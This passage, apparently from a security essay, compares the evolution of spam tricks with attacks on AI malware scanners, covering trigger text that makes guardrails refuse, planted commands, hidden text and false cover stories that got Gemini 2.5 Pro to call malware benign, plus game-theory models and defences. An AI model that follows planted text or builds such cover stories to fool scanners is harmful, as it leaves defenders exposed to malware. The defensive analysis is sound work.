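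Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and use them less. That is plausible, but developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a common trick may fade even without a rule against it. Nearly every filter release was best at detecting spam from the year before it came out, so some of the decline may have begun before the release. The study doesn't compare these tricks with others that no rule detected.

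The sharpest decline is also open to doubt. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013), which uses the same archive, reports that one of the archive's traps received a flood of spam in 2006, mostly duplicates, and that the archive's owner then disabled the trap. Spammers may have reacted to the new rules in 2007, or the archive may just have stopped receiving one kind of spam.

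jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), by the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, follows a single rule more closely. The rule detected an unusual format in the line that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and none of its wanted mail. Anyone could read the rule in the project's public code from May 2004, but it caught about as much spam as before for the next four months. After SpamAssassin released it in September, its matches declined very slowly, and it was still catching a good portion of spam the following May. Mason picked this rule to show that a successful one can last, so it may not be typical.

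Spammers and filters may have changed at about the same pace overall. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter's effectiveness didn't change substantially over two years.

### Why spammers keep a trick that filters detect

Guerra and colleagues grouped the spam by which filter releases caught it. Only the 2007 and 2009 releases reliably caught one group. They caught about 99% of it, but it still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Another group, which the researchers call classical spam, probably named products such as Viagra undisguised. The 2003 release already caught 79% of this group, but classical spam was still about 20% of all spam in 2010.

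Low cost explains how spammers could afford to keep using a trick that filters detected, but not why they kept some tricks and dropped others. Sending another million messages is so cheap that a campaign can be worthwhile even if filters block nearly all of it. But writing a subject line in capitals costs nothing either, and spammers largely gave that up.

Spammers may also have counted on people with outdated filters. This explanation fits the larger group, since the 2005 release caught only 22% of it. Anyone still using that release would have received most of those messages, unless a blacklist or some other check stopped them. The explanation doesn't fit classical spam, because even a filter seven years out of date would have blocked most of it. Those senders could reach only people with very old filters or none. The archive shows what spammers sent to the traps, not what reached inboxes,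 so it can't show whether either group made money.

Many senders may have been using old software. Mason suspected that spammers had pirated copies of bulk-mailing programs and couldn't get updates. A program could add the unusual line format without its user noticing, and the format would disappear only as people replaced the program. This would fit the rule's slow decline and explain why old and new kinds of spam circulated at the same time. In 2010, the newest rules were the best match for 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. But neither source identified the programs that produced the messages, so the evidence is indirect.

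A rule may also be worth too few points to block a message by itself, because legitimate mail matches it too. If a message gets 3 points for its wording and 1 for being written only in HTML, it stays below the threshold of 5, and the spammer has no reason to change the format. Spam written only in HTML did fall less than the other declining features in the table, from 28% to 18%. But the archives in these studies contain only spam, so they can't show how often legitimate mail matched each rule. This explanation doesn't fit Mason's rule, which lasted although it matched no legitimate mail.

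Mason also suggested that SpamAssassin wasn't an important target. A spammer who wanted to reach customers of AOL, then a very large email provider, only had to get past AOL's filters.

### Tricks that come back

A spam trick that seems to have disappeared may return. Wang and colleagues examined 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and found that the share containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in 2006 and 2008. The share containing links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. A study that ended in 2006 would have found both declining. HTML and links are not tricks in themselves, but spammers used both for disguises, such as shortened web addresses that hide where a link leads.

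Other changes lasted longer. Spammers often copied messages to long lists of recipients between 1999 and 2004, but did so much less between 2011 and 2013. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because filters had begun to count recipients and people had learned to distrust such messages, though they didn't test either idea. Between 1999 and 2013, the average number of computers that handled a message on its way to the archive rose from two to almost eight, which the researchers think made senders harder to trace.

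An old trick can work again if the filter's developers have deleted the rule for it. SpamAssassin's 2009 release added 92 rules and removed 253. In 2010, a growing share of spam matched the 2007 rules better than the 2009 ones. Guerra and colleagues suspect that some spammers had gone back to an old tactic because the new release detected it poorly, and they suggest using old and new filters together.

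### Hidden text after more than twenty years

Hidden text is a clear case of coexistence. eWeek's *Spam War*, a review of spam in 2003, described spammers who broke up words with white characters on a white background or characters of size zero. These characters jumbled the text that the filter processed, while readers still saw normal words.

Cisco Talos reported in January 2025 that emails with hidden text had become more common in the second half of 2024. One phishing email in English contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's filter labeled it as French. That could help an attacker if a filter applies different rules to each language. In March, Talos described newer ways to hide text, such as making it transparent, moving it 9,999 pixels off the screen, or trimming it to a shape with no area. It left out zero-sized characters because security specialists already knew about them.

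Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a third report from 2025, found several common ways of hiding content much more often in spam than in wanted mail. But its sample, about a month of emails, included only those that customers had reclassified because they disagreed with the filter's verdict. Hidden content could be more or less common in other mail, so the comparison doesn't give a likelihood ratio for an ordinary inbox.

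Honest senders hide content too. Marketing emails often contain invisible images that are used to track when someone opens the message, and many emails include separate layouts for phones and computers and show only one. A rule that counts any hidden content would therefore need a low score, while a rule for invisible characters between the letters of a bank's name could have a much higher one.

The same trick now works on language models. Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the code of a phishing email and asked about the sender's intent. Adding a small piece of hidden text changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "positive". The demonstration used a single email, but a spam filter that relied on the model's answer could have let the message through. Cisco Talos recommends detecting hidden text and removing it before any other part of the filter reads the message.

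Hidden text can count as one old trick or many new ones, depending on how broadly a rule defines it. A spammer can evade a rule for zero-sized characters by making the text transparent. A filter that compares the text on the screen with the text in the code would catch both, and would also have worked in 2003.

### What to expect from trigger text

The comments in Hades and GuardBreaker are as easy to change as a subject line in capitals, so the spam record suggests that attackers who follow published defences will abandon that exact wording fairly soon. A group like UAC-0099, which wrote GuardBreaker for one target, can change its text for every attack, which bulk spammers had less reason to do.

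Other attackers will probably keep using the old wording. Anyone who reuses a Hades file without editing it will also copy its comment, just as users of pirated mailing software copied its odd formatting. Rules for known trigger text could therefore keep catching careless attackers for years while missing the most capable ones. These rules are also easy to keep, so defenders have little reason to delete them the way SpamAssassin's developers deleted theirs.

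Defenders can now react faster than SpamAssassin's users could. The six releases that Guerra and colleagues tested came out between 9 and 29 months apart, and each user then had to install the update. Services that filtered mail centrally were already quicker in 2006. Taipei Times (2006) describes spammers who put stock tips in pictures, which word-based filters couldn't read. The trick worked only briefly because MessageLabs, which filtered its clients' mail on its own servers, made a digital fingerprint of the pictures and blocked them. A scanning service could likewise apply a new rule for trigger text to every customer within hours.

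That would leave fewer outdated scanners for attackers to exploit, although some operators run their own models and rarely update them. It would not stop people from copying old files, and attackers who test their files against the service would learn sooner that they needed new wording. A delay of even a few hours would still have been too long to protect the first victims of Hades.

A company that updates its model centrally can stop a trigger from working for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with its test string. The string may still remain on websites, because the owners who put it there have no particular reason to remove it, and some may not know that it has stopped working. A rule that matches the string would then find mostly harmless copies.

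## From stopping the scanner to persuading it

The fourth premise of the signature argument is that attackers have no easy substitute for trigger text that works as well and is harder to detect. The most promising candidate is a false explanation of the file. The attacker lets the AI scanner finish its analysis, but gives it an innocent reason for everything suspicious it finds.

### Three kinds of planted text

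A command tells the model what to do, such as Skynet's instruction to report no malware. Forbidden content, such as the weapons text in Hades and GuardBreaker, makes a guardrail cut off the analysis. A false account misdescribes the file and leaves the model to draw the wrong conclusion.

Whoever wrote tidy-dates, the hypothetical package that steals passwords, could use any of these. To give a false explanation, they might describe the package's long scrambled string as a compressed table of time zones. Legitimate packages contain such tables, with comments explaining them.

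| | Command | Forbidden content | False account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Clean verdict | No verdict | Clean verdict |
| What has to go wrong | The model obeys text in a file | A guardrail fires and the pipeline fails open | The model believes a claim it hasn't checked |
| What the wording exposes | Orders to an AI system | A subject that doesn't belong in the file | Often nothing |
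| What else a defender can find | Little, if the command works | A refusal | A claim that may conflict with the facts |

A pipeline that holds every file the model refuses to analyze stops attacks that use forbidden content to trigger a refusal. It would still let tidy-dates through if the explanation about time zones misled the model.

Real planted text can mix the three. FRUITSHELL, the script that posed as a prime number generator, also contained a sentence telling AI systems that they had no need to analyse the file. A real prime number generator would have little reason to include that sentence, so a rule could match it even though the claim about primes was ordinary.

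### The ALIBI experiment

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks, commands and a false account, on the same malware. The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from a public collection and built a simple AI scanner. A conventional program extracted each file's readable text, technical details and list of system functions, and a language model then judged the file malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the 50 malicious, and the researchers measured the attacks on those 35.

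Explicit commands changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign, but a false account presenting the file as part of a security product changed 30. The added text never ran and didn't change the program's behaviour. It also hid nothing, so the model could still see that the program could capture the screen and read the clipboard, but security products do these things too.

Explaining the file's behaviour mattered more than offering reassurance. In a separate comparison on Gemini, text that called the file an academic sample without explaining its behaviour produced 14 benign verdicts out of 35. Text claiming that the file belonged to an authorised security test produced 18, and the security product story produced 29.

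The researchers also tried the false account on two other models and on 40 malicious Linux programs. "Downgraded" in the table means the verdict changed from malicious to one of the other three.

| Model | Windows, benign | Windows, downgraded | Linux, benign | Linux, downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
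| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a file benign. Their downgrades of Windows files could still help an attacker, because analysts usually start with the files marked malicious. The table may overcount these downgrades, because Choi and colleagues measured them against Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have rated some of the files only suspicious before anyone added the text. When the two models kept a malicious verdict, their stated confidence fell by about 0.07 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.02 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 1.

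When Claude still judged a file malicious, it often treated the false account itself as evidence against the file. It noted that legitimate products rarely contain text defending themselves to people who take programs apart, and it checked whether the file's functions matched the product described in the account.

The Linux programs mostly resembled malware that hijacks routers, cameras and similar devices, and the security product story explained their features less well. An attacker may therefore need a different story for each kind of malware. Writing one wouldn't take much work, since the researchers wrote theirs before the test and didn't revise it in response to the models' answers.

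These samples are small, so even with zero benign verdicts in 35 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 8%. That might be enough for an attacker who publishes hundreds of files. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the oldest of the three models, and all three had newer successors by December 2026.

More importantly for the fourth premise, the study compared the false account with commands, not with trigger text. Cohen's tests suggest that the better choice depends on the scanner. Weapons text might work against a scanner that uses Claude and fails open, where a false account would not. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the false account would probably be better because it also gets past a scanner that fails closed. This comparison is rough because Cohen tested a different file.

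### Telling the model to be sceptical

Choi and colleagues then changed Gemini's standing instructions to warn it that an attacker may control any text, labels or technical details in a file, and to tell it to treat a file's claims about itself as unproven. The new instructions didn't mention cover stories. In a new run on the 35 Windows files, Gemini called 29 benign with the old instructions and 15 (42.9%) with the new ones. It called 13 of the other 20 malicious and gave 7 an intermediate verdict. The new instructions prevented 14 benign verdicts and caused no new ones.

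However, the test included no harmless files. Real security products also contain their makers' names and descriptions of what they monitor, and a more suspicious model might flag them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes work by Shahriar and colleagues, who added misleading context to program code and asked eight models to find security flaws. The context mainly changed how willing the models were to flag code, rather than how well they told flawed code from sound code. If sceptical instructions work the same way, some of the 14 corrected verdicts would reflect a greater willingness to flag files, which would also cause new false alarms.

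### False accounts in source code

Researchers have tested false accounts more thoroughly on AI code reviewers, which look for programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit. In a different paper also named *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had an AI agent write working code that contained such a mistake, with a comment falsely claiming the code was safe. The comments deceived each of four review systems in more than 90% of 125 cases.

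The agent had a large advantage because it saw the reviewer's reasoning after each attempt and could revise the comment for up to five rounds. A short comment without revision was much less effective. The reviewers also ran on small or old models, including GPT-4o.

Other results conflict. According to *Trusting the Tool*, Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers by repeatedly refining the description submitted with the code, while cruder descriptions sometimes raised suspicion. But Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. Refinement may explain much of the difference, as it did when spammers tested which words a filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) notes that attackers can often practise against a reviewer's publicly visible settings, whereas the reviewer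 gets one chance to detect the attack.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that instructions to distrust comments gave limited protection here too. Two changes to the system helped much more. In one, a separate request analysed the code without its comments, and the reviewer was given the result. In the other, a second model removed any comment that the visible code couldn't confirm. Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against deleting every comment because comments had helped models detect real flaws in earlier research.

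Comparing a scanner's results with and without comments could expose the planted text, as it can after a refusal. If the scanner labels tidy-dates malicious without its comments and clean with them, the defender knows to check what the comments claim. An honest comment that explains something odd can also change the result this way, but the test doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

### Checking the claim

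Some false statements are easy to check against a file's provenance, the record of who made it and how it reached the user. A software company signs a program by using a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. Anyone can check that code with the company's public key, which a certificate links to the company's name. An attacker who types that name into a file still can't produce the company's signature without the secret key.

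Choi and colleagues recommend doing these checks with ordinary software before the model sees the file. The software would mark each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model wouldn't have to guess whether a company's name was genuine. It could also compare the file's size, name and version number with those of the real product. The researchers haven't tested such a system.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware whose label and signature don't match. It installs itself under a label resembling those of Apple's system services, but its signature is "ad hoc", which means it doesn't identify a developer. Many harmless programs have ad hoc signatures, and a label alone proves little, but an Apple system service should have Apple's signature.

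A defender can also run the file on an isolated machine. If tidy-dates is described as unpacking a table of time zones but opens the user's saved passwords, the description is false. This test is less conclusive for malware that poses as a security product, because a real one might also watch the screen and contact a remote server. In that case, it is better to check for the supposed maker's digital signature, since makers of security products normally sign them.

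Conventional scanners may detect the malware whatever the story says, though planted text can affect them too. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, detected 39 of the 50 Windows files in the ALIBI experiment, but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers added the false story. The additions changed features of the file that Defender's rules relied on, even though Defender didn't interpret the story.

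Some mismatches are weak evidence of an attack, because many honest programmers never sign their work and some repackage software that still names its original maker. If 1 in 1,000 harmless packages made an unsupported claim, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks, as they would if trigger text appeared in harmless packages at that rate. A claim that contradicts the facts is much stronger evidence than one that nobody can confirm.

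Other false claims hold up even when a defender checks who made them. The Hades attackers used the projects' real accounts, and if they had also altered the public source code, it would have matched their packages. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's agent deliberately made claims that the reviewer couldn't confirm or refute from the code at hand, including invented results from testing tools. A defender could repeat the tests, but doing so for every comment would be too expensive.

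### What attackers have done so far

FRUITSHELL, which used a false account, dates from January 2025, about 17 months before Hades, so attackers didn't begin with forbidden content and then turn to false accounts. Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL was first uploaded to VirusTotal, Fetterman found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four separate attackers. They hadn't adapted the story to their own programs, so a signature for the original comment would have matched every copy.

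Attackers can also give a false account of the analysis instead of the file. The Mac spyware that SentinelLABS examined, which it links to North Korea with high confidence, contained 38 fake system messages about an expired session, exhausted memory or disk space, and repeated failed operations. A model that treated these messages as real might abandon the analysis or cut it short, so the attackers were using deception to prevent a verdict. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether the messages worked on any model. In a related experiment, Crawford, Phillips and McClure planted text that misrepresented the output of a tool the model was using to examine a program.

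The 38 messages were conspicuous, but ordinary antivirus engines still missed the spyware. A month after someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, none of the site's static engines, which judge files without running them, flagged it. Planted text like this would make an easy signature, but only once someone writes a rule for it. The rule Apple had issued for the file matched only its hash and would have missed a copy with a single changed character.

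The clearest sign that attackers changed their method is a difference in trigger text. According to SentinelLABS, leaked Shai-Hulud code contained Claude's test string, while the Hades wave in June opened with weapons text. Anthropic had disabled the string by May, which would have given attackers a good reason to switch. But the worm's source code was public by then, so different people may have chosen the two texts.

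ESET's discovery of GuardBreaker shows that a capable group was still using forbidden content in August 2026. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on an analysis of 35,878 skills, which are sets of instructions that people add to AI agents. The attackers it describes hid text from reviewers rather than trying to persuade them. No published report from autumn 2026 documents an attacker replacing trigger text with a false account fitted to the malware, as researchers did in the ALIBI experiment.

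Such attacks would be hard to recognise, though. Cisco Talos' *Introducing CAIRN* (2026) presents a free set of tools for finding malware that uses or targets AI. One of its search filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. That filter would find FRUITSHELL's comment but could miss a false product description, which need not address anyone.

Malware authors also impersonated legitimate software long before AI scanners existed. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro described malicious programs, with names such as PDF Editor and Recipe Lister, that their makers had disguised to look entirely legitimate. An AI scanner reads the same names and descriptions as the victim, so a disguise meant for people could also mislead the scanner, and analysts might not record this as an attack on AI.

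### A limit on the signature argument

The ALIBI results contradict the fourth premise for a scanner built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The premise still holds, for now, for the two models that never gave a benign verdict. Where it fails, a rule that detects weapons text may only drive attackers to a method the rule can't detect. A false account doesn't set off guardrails, so the signature argument could still be right about attacks that do, but it fails as a general claim about attacks on AI scanners.

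Fetterman's argument that planted text is always detectable because it is always plaintext has a similar limit. The false account in the experiment was also plaintext, and the scanner extracted it easily, but the defender could not tell it from a true account by reading it. Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026) also shows how little wording can reveal. It reports that ordinary English prose can carry forbidden requests past fast AI filters.

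A mismatch between claim and fact can still become a detection signature. A rule could flag any file that names a particular company as its maker but lacks that company's valid digital signature. To evade this rule by rewording the planted text, the attacker would have to drop the company's name. The false claim would therefore give defenders evidence that they wouldn't find in an unsigned file without it.

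Dropping checkable details may also make a story less convincing. The vague claim about an academic sample fooled Gemini half as often as the detailed one about a security product. But the invented test results that deceived the code reviewers were both detailed and laborious to check, so attackers can sometimes add detail without making a story easy to check.

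## Where attackers and defenders settle

If defenders screen files for trigger text, attackers have a reason to drop it. Once they do, defenders have a reason to stop screening, which would let the trick work again. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show where this contest might settle into an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium lasts only while the costs and tools stay the same, and it need not be good for either side.

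### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can alter only spam, loses utility with each change, and gains utility when a message gets through. The filter's owner gains utility from correct decisions and loses it from wrong ones. In the experiments, each delivered spam message added 20 to the spammer's utility and each added word subtracted 1, so adding more than about 20 words to a message would have left the spammer worse off.

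The researchers proved that a simple version of this game always has an equilibrium, but finding one is usually impractical. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2^1,024 possible filters. So they had the two sides take turns. The spammer found the lowest-effort changes that would defeat an ordinary word-counting filter, and the filter then adapted to them.

For each incoming message x′, the adapted filter worked out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and added up their probabilities:

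P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would send as x′

The researchers tested this on 2,412 wanted messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the adapted filter missed 93. When the spammer used synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted filter missed 164.

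In the added-word test, the adapted filter also blocked no wanted mail, while the ordinary one blocked two wanted messages. If a spammer disguises every message, one that looks like undisguised spam is probably harmless. But the adapted filter had a large advantage in these tests, because it was given the spammer's exact costs and method.

When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a spam filter keep taking turns, the two never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added innocent words until the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the spammer could use them again. A defender can avoid this cycle by keeping old rules after attackers stop triggering them.

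### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built spam filters this way. The filter's owner moves first and chooses the filter that will do best after the senders adjust to it. This setup fits cases where a spammer can test messages against the filter, or where an attacker can download a detector or buy access to the model behind an AI scanner.

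A spam filter designed for simultaneous moves is safe only if the spammer knows nothing about it and acts rationally, and the game has only one equilibrium. A filter designed for the worst case is too pessimistic, because spammers want to make money rather than do the filter's owner as much harm as possible.

Brückner and Scheffer trained each kind of filter on sets of 400 old messages and tested it on later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a standard filter 69 times and significantly worse 6 times. Compared with the filter designed for simultaneous moves, it was significantly better 16 times and significantly worse 14 times. Anticipating the spammer's response mattered much more than modelling who moved first. The advantage shrank as the filters got more training data, and almost disappeared in a collection that covered only a few months.

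The model also predicted that senders would change their messages less when it assigned a higher penalty to changes. At a low penalty, they added or removed about 32 words per spam message and 3 per wanted message. At a high penalty, they altered fewer than 2 words per spam message and left wanted mail alone.

Lowd and Meek proved in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker can evade a filter without seeing it, if the filter adds up a weight for each word. The attacker starts with a message that the filter accepts and notes how it differs from the spam they want to send. They then undo every difference that isn't needed to get past the filter, and look for single changes that can replace two others. When neither step works, the message has less than twice the minimum number of changes needed. Guardrails are more complicated than these filters, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them, but the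 same kind of trial and error might still work.

Other models treat the players as whole populations. In *A Game Theoretic Model of Spam E-Mailing*, Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis (2005) modelled spammers and email users as two opposing communities. They used the model to predict which strategies each would eventually adopt and to tune filters accordingly.

An equilibrium in such games is often mixed, meaning that players choose at random among several options. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), a defender decides whether an intruder is a spy or a spammer by comparing the number of attacks with a threshold. A defender who always used the same threshold would be predictable, so at equilibrium the defender chooses at random among several. These thresholds must all give the same payoff, or the defender would use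 only the best, and this condition makes it possible to calculate a mixed equilibrium.

### A game with trigger text

The table gives invented figures for the share of malicious files that a defender catches.

| Malicious file | Defender doesn't screen for trigger text | Defender screens for it |
|---|---|---|
| Without trigger text | 80% | 80% |
| With trigger text | 30% | 99% |

If no defender screens for trigger text, every attacker should add it. But if every attacker adds it, every defender should screen for it, and then every attacker should stop. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which attackers add trigger text some of the time and defenders screen for it some of the time.

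Let s be the share of defenders who screen. An attacker whose file reaches a random defender gains nothing from trigger text when defenders catch both kinds of file equally often:

0.30(1 − s) + 0.99s = 0.80

0.69s = 0.50

s ≈ 0.72

The trick therefore stops paying once more than about 72% of defenders screen.

For the defender, suppose that screening costs 0.01 per file, 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, and each missed attack costs 10,000. Let t be the share of malicious files that contain trigger text. Screening raises the chance of catching such a file by 0.69, so it breaks even when

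0.001 × t × 0.69 × 10,000 = 0.01

6.9t = 0.01

t ≈ 0.0014

At equilibrium, about 0.14% of malicious files contain trigger text. If 1,000 of a million files are malicious, one or two of those contain it. Defenders catch 80% of the files with trigger text, the same rate as for other malware, so attackers gain nothing from the trick on average. Defenders' only loss from the trick comes from screening, about 0.007 per file across all defenders. They lose 2 per file to ordinary malware that gets through.

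Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs and benefits. Halving the cost of screening halves the share of attackers who use trigger text, but the share of defenders who screen stays at 72%.

A match is also weaker evidence of an attack at equilibrium, because the rule has driven most attackers away and the remaining matches are mainly harmless. In the earlier example where 1 in 100,000 harmless packages contained trigger text, 83% of matches were malicious. At equilibrium, only about 13% would be.

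Investigating those false alarms adds to the cost of screening. If each costs 10 to investigate and 1 harmless file in 1,000 matches, they add 0.01 per file. This doubles the cost of screening, and the equilibrium share of malicious files with trigger text also doubles, to about 0.29%.

### Cheap rules and unequal defenders

A simple phrase search might cost far less than 0.01 per file. At 0.00001, it is worth running even if only 1 malicious file in 690,000 contains trigger text. At that cost, a company that scans files for many customers could add the rule for all of them and leave it on permanently. Every defender would then screen for trigger text, and attackers would have no reason to use it.

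That assumes the rule recognises the text. Suppose everyone screens and catches every file that matches, but the rule recognises only a share r of the trigger texts that attackers write. The trick stops paying when

r + 0.30(1 − r) = 0.80

r ≈ 0.71

A rule that recognises less than about 71% of trigger texts won't deter attackers, even if every defender uses it.

Defenders also differ in how much they have to lose, and those with less to lose can determine how common the attack becomes. Suppose a missed attack costs 10,000 for 60% of defenders but only 100 for the other 40%, and screening again costs 0.01. The first group will screen, but 60% isn't enough to make the trick unprofitable. Attackers will use it more until the second group has reason to screen too, which happens when about 14% of malicious files contain trigger text, a hundred times the earlier figure.

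Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, found a similar effect in a model of email. People who get a better filter receive less spam, but spammers may send more in total, so people who keep their old filters may receive more.

How most defenders behave matters less to an attacker with a single target. A group like UAC-0099, which wrote GuardBreaker, only needs to know whether its target screens. If the target doesn't, trigger text is worth adding even when almost everyone else screens.

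### Four possible outcomes

The contest could end in at least four ways.

| Outcome | Condition | What defenders would see |
|---|---|---|
| The trick dies out | Most defenders screen with a good rule, and it is cheap enough to keep after attacks stop | Trigger text only in old or copied malware |
| It persists at a low level | Screening is costly, or many defenders have little to lose | Occasional trigger text, mostly effective against defenders who don't screen |
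| Attackers move to subtler text | Another kind of text gets more malware through | Few matches and more false clean verdicts |
| The benefit disappears | A change in the guardrail or the software around it stops trigger text from helping | Trigger text that no longer protects any malware |

Careless and capable attackers may end up in different rows.

The third outcome can happen while most defenders are still unprotected. Suppose a false description of the file reduces the share of malware that defenders catch to 50%, whether or not they screen for trigger text. Once 29% of defenders screen, attackers do better with the false description than with trigger text, and defenders end up catching 50% of malware instead of 80%. Screening may therefore appear to have stopped an attack when attackers have only switched to a more effective one. Whether such a description exists depends on the scanner.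 In the ALIBI experiment, a false account worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but never got a clean verdict from two other models.

Attackers have options other than persuasion. ESET's *GuardBreaker* suggests that they could disguise malicious code as confidential data or use file types that only their own tools can process.

For the fourth outcome, suppose that defenders who don't screen catch a share c of files with trigger text, instead of 30%. The share of defenders who must screen to make the trick unprofitable is then

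s = (0.80 − c) / (0.99 − c)

If c rises to 60%, about 51% of defenders must screen. The share falls to 21% when c is 75%, and to zero when c is 80%. Anthropic removed the need to screen for its own test string by disabling the string. An operator can get the same result for other trigger text by using a pipeline that fails closed.

The trick hasn't died out yet. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) described it to a general audience on 12 June 2026, and Markovic reported GuardBreaker 80 days later. The trick could be persisting at a low level or starting to become more common.

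Nobody has published the share of malicious files in real use that contain trigger text, which would help to distinguish these. Fetterman's 84 samples are a count without a total, so they don't provide that share. Collections of samples can also misrepresent real attacks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 pieces of malware that involved AI in some way, and only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's main security product. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests and files submitted by researchers.

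### Whether to loosen the guardrails

AI companies could bring about the fourth outcome by making their guardrails trigger less often. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, is among the critics who blame over-refusal. In their view, the attack works because companies have trained their systems to stop at a forbidden subject even when a defender is asking.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this criticism. It argues that refusals can block harmless defensive work while letting through malicious requests from people who hide their intent. If so, some refusals hinder defenders a lot without stopping many attackers.

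Others blame the way defenders build their scanners. Fetterman argues that defenders should keep their AI tools but build them to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. That would help against a planted command, but not when a separate classifier blocks the file. ESET gives the more general advice to find out where each AI tool is used in the decision process and what happens when it refuses.

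Loosening a guardrail could also let through the requests it was meant to stop. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The company blocked them voluntarily, and Gounder points out that no law guards against such use. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who warned that AI could let people disguise dangerous work as legitimate research.

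These cases look very different from a crude comment at the top of a script, so a company might try to exempt text inside files that a user wants checked. But someone who wanted help with a weapon could then put the request in a file and ask the model to explain or complete it. The guardrail would need to judge what the answer would reveal, which is harder than recognising its topic.

There are also options between allowing a request and refusing it. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, lists allowing a request while monitoring it, allowing it after verifying the user, and refusing it while monitoring the user. Verified security companies could get access that the public doesn't have. Weber, a former US defence official also quoted by The New York Times, similarly wants to limit the most capable biological tools to trusted researchers.

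Verification would probably do little against Hades, however. A verified security company might get a more permissive cybersecurity guardrail, but the comment in Hades also included requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Malware analysts don't need help with those, so their work gives little reason to relax the guardrails that cover them.

Monitoring has limits too. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes judging each request by its content, but acknowledges that this could miss attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

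For automated scanning, those who blame pipeline design have the stronger case. Holding refused files for another check removes the attacker's advantage and doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A false refusal then leads to one extra check, whereas a guardrail failure that helps someone build a weapon could contribute to many deaths.

Critics of over-refusal have the stronger case when an analyst needs the model's help to understand an attack. Holding the file doesn't answer the analyst's question, and a second model may be slower or less capable. Hugging Face lost time this way while investigating its break-in in July 2026.

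### How spam settled

Spam reached the second outcome, although it persisted at a high level. In *Spamscatter*, Anderson, Fleizach and colleagues cite industry estimates that spam made up over 80% of email in 2006, or as many as 85 billion messages a day. The security company Kaspersky put the share at a little under half in 2025.

Besides content rules, mail providers used blacklists of computers known to send spam. *Modelling Incentives for Email Blocking Strategies* (2005) counted well over 600 such lists. Blacklists also produced false positives. In late 2004 customers accused the American company Verizon of blocking all mail servers outside the United States, and the dispute went to court. The paper argues that a provider should weigh the benefit of blacklisting a sender before doing so.

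Spammers responded by sending from thousands of hijacked computers, which were much easier to replace than the websites where they sold things. Anderson and colleagues followed the links in about 150,000 spam messages a day and found more than 2,000 scams. Only 6% hosted their websites on more than one physical machine. One software scam sent its messages through 85 computers in more than 30 countries but ran its shop on three servers in China and Russia.

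The shops also lasted longer than the messages that advertised them. More than half of the spam campaigns ended within 12 hours, while half of the scams stayed online for at least a week. Shutting down one server could therefore cut off a whole campaign's income, whereas blocking one sending computer hardly mattered. But only about 30% of the spam contained links, which limited this approach. Messages promoting cheap shares, for example, didn't need a website.

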